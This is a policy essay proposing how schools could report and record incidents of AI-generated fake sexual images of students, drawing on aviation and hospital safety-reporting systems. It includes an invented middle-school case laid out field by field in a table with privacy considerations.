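American aviation separates accident investigation from voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an accident, and the board investigates. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report anything short of an accident to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it adds a report to its database. The Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, and a pilot who files within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for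 an unintentional violation. These protections don't cover reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities.

Two features of NASA's reporting system would suit schools. First, NASA has no power to punish pilots, which makes it easier for them to admit mistakes to it. Schools could likewise send their accounts of what went wrong to a university or a child protection charity instead of the department that oversees them. Second, the system makes an exception for crimes. Making a fake sexual image of a child is often a crime, so no school should be able to file a confidential account instead of calling the authorities. The protection would cover staff who called late and are willing to explain why.

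A family suing the school would object that such protection hides the best evidence. In American health care, federal law generally keeps hospitals' confidential reports to patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but the patient's medical record stays available to the court. Under a similar rule for schools, a judge could still see the log of who knew what and when, and only the school's later analysis of it would be private. This seems a fair compromise, though a lawyer would have to make sure that schools did not start moving the log into the private part.

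In 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events in which Medicare patients were harmed, largely because staff did not see the events as something to report. The assistant principal at Issaquah similarly asked the detective what she was supposed to report. A form would miss her case if it relied on staff to recognise a "serious AI incident", but would catch it if it asked whether any student had said there was a fake sexual image of a schoolmate.

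The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended in 1999 that hospitals be required to report deaths and serious harm, and be able to report lesser errors and near misses confidentially. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for a similar system for AI incidents, combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

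Combining mandatory, voluntary and anonymous reports makes sense for schools because each kind has a different bias. Only mandatory reports can produce a rate, since every school has to answer, but staff may do the minimum, and principals may avoid learning about incidents they would have to report. Voluntary reports tend to be fuller and more candid, but they come disproportionately from schools that are proud of their response or badly shaken by it. Anonymous reports from students reveal cases that no adult knows about, but some describe incidents that never happened. A state that wants to know how many schools have had a case should require a short report from every school and make a detailed account voluntary.

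An airline can repair an aircraft that one of its pilots reports, but a school can't repair a nudify app that it neither bought nor chose. Most of what a school could learn from a report concerns its own response, and the facts about the tool are useful mainly to police, regulators and courts. In March 2026, for example, three high school students in Tennessee sued an AI company over sexual images made from their real photos, on behalf of what their lawsuit describes as thousands of people, according to Fortune (2026). If schools recorded which tools were used, those records would help show whether one product was behind many cases.

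### An invented case, field by field

Suppose that on Monday 5 October 2026, at 9.10 a.m., a girl tells the counsellor at a public middle school that a boy has a fake nude of her on his phone. By 9.50 the counsellor has reached the child abuse hotline and the police. The principal takes the boy's phone, switches it off and gives it to an officer before lunch. At first the school knows of pictures of four girls, but by December the police have found pictures of nine. The boy, who is 13, admits making them.

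The police and child protection workers need all of this, with names and exact times. The state's learning file needs much less:

| Field | Entry in the learning file | Who receives the detail | Privacy risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First knowledge | Autumn 2026; a student depicted told a counsellor | Police and child protection: exact time and her name | High if exact, because people could match the date to news reports |
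| Referral | Police and child protection, within one hour | Police and child protection: time of each call | Low |
| Number depicted | 4 at first, 9 after 90 days | Police and child protection: the nine names; each family: only its own child's case | Medium; in a small school, students may try to work out who the others are |
| Type of tool | Nudify app, free, found through an advertisement | Police and the consumer regulator: the app's name | Low for students, but publishing the name would advertise the app |
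| Evidence kept | Phone secured the same day; staff copied no image | Police: the phone and the witness notes | Low as entered; the notes identify witnesses |
| Support given | Boy's timetable changed; counselling offered to all nine | Title IX coordinator: each girl's arrangements | High if anyone adds who accepted counselling |
| Outcome | Admitted; suspended for ten days; diverted from court | School board and juvenile authorities: the boy's file | High for the boy, whose absence classmates noticed |

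The file records intervals instead of dates because a date can identify a school. Anyone can look up that Lake Zurich received its report on 26 February 2026. If Illinois published a row with that date, a classmate could learn how many girls the pictures showed and what happened to the boys, even if the row left out the school's name. Intervals are also more useful to researchers, who want to know whether schools call within an hour or within a week and have little use for the exact day.

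The published version would need to be vaguer still. The state could give the number of students depicted as a range, such as "five to nine", group schools by region and withhold any row that is the only one from its region. This would make it harder for parents to check their own school. Illinois lets parents request a school's number of bullying incidents and redacts anything that could identify a child. That is a reasonable compromise for a broad category like bullying, but when a school reports a single incident of fake sexual images, the count alone can be enough for students to know exactly who was involved.

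Schools should report each incident twice, first within a few days and again after about three months. The first report would record what staff knew when they had to decide how to respond, and the second would correct it. Police in Lancaster first identified 22 victims and later 60, so a count that closed after a week would have missed most of them. Each report should give the outcome one of a few fixed labels, such as alleged, admitted, found by the school or found by a court, so that rumours are not counted the same way as adjudicated cases.

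The form would end with a voluntary question about what staff would do differently, and the answer would go to the independent body. In the invented case, the counsellor might write that she let the girl return to a lesson with the boy while she made her calls. Other counsellors would most want to read this, although investigators would not need it and it could embarrass her in front of her principal.

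Schools with no known cases should also have to file, entering a zero, so that the state can distinguish them from schools that didn't send in the form. A zero would mean only that adults at the school knew of no cases. If the state also surveyed students anonymously every few years, it could find the districts where teenagers often report such pictures but schools never do, and follow up with those districts first.
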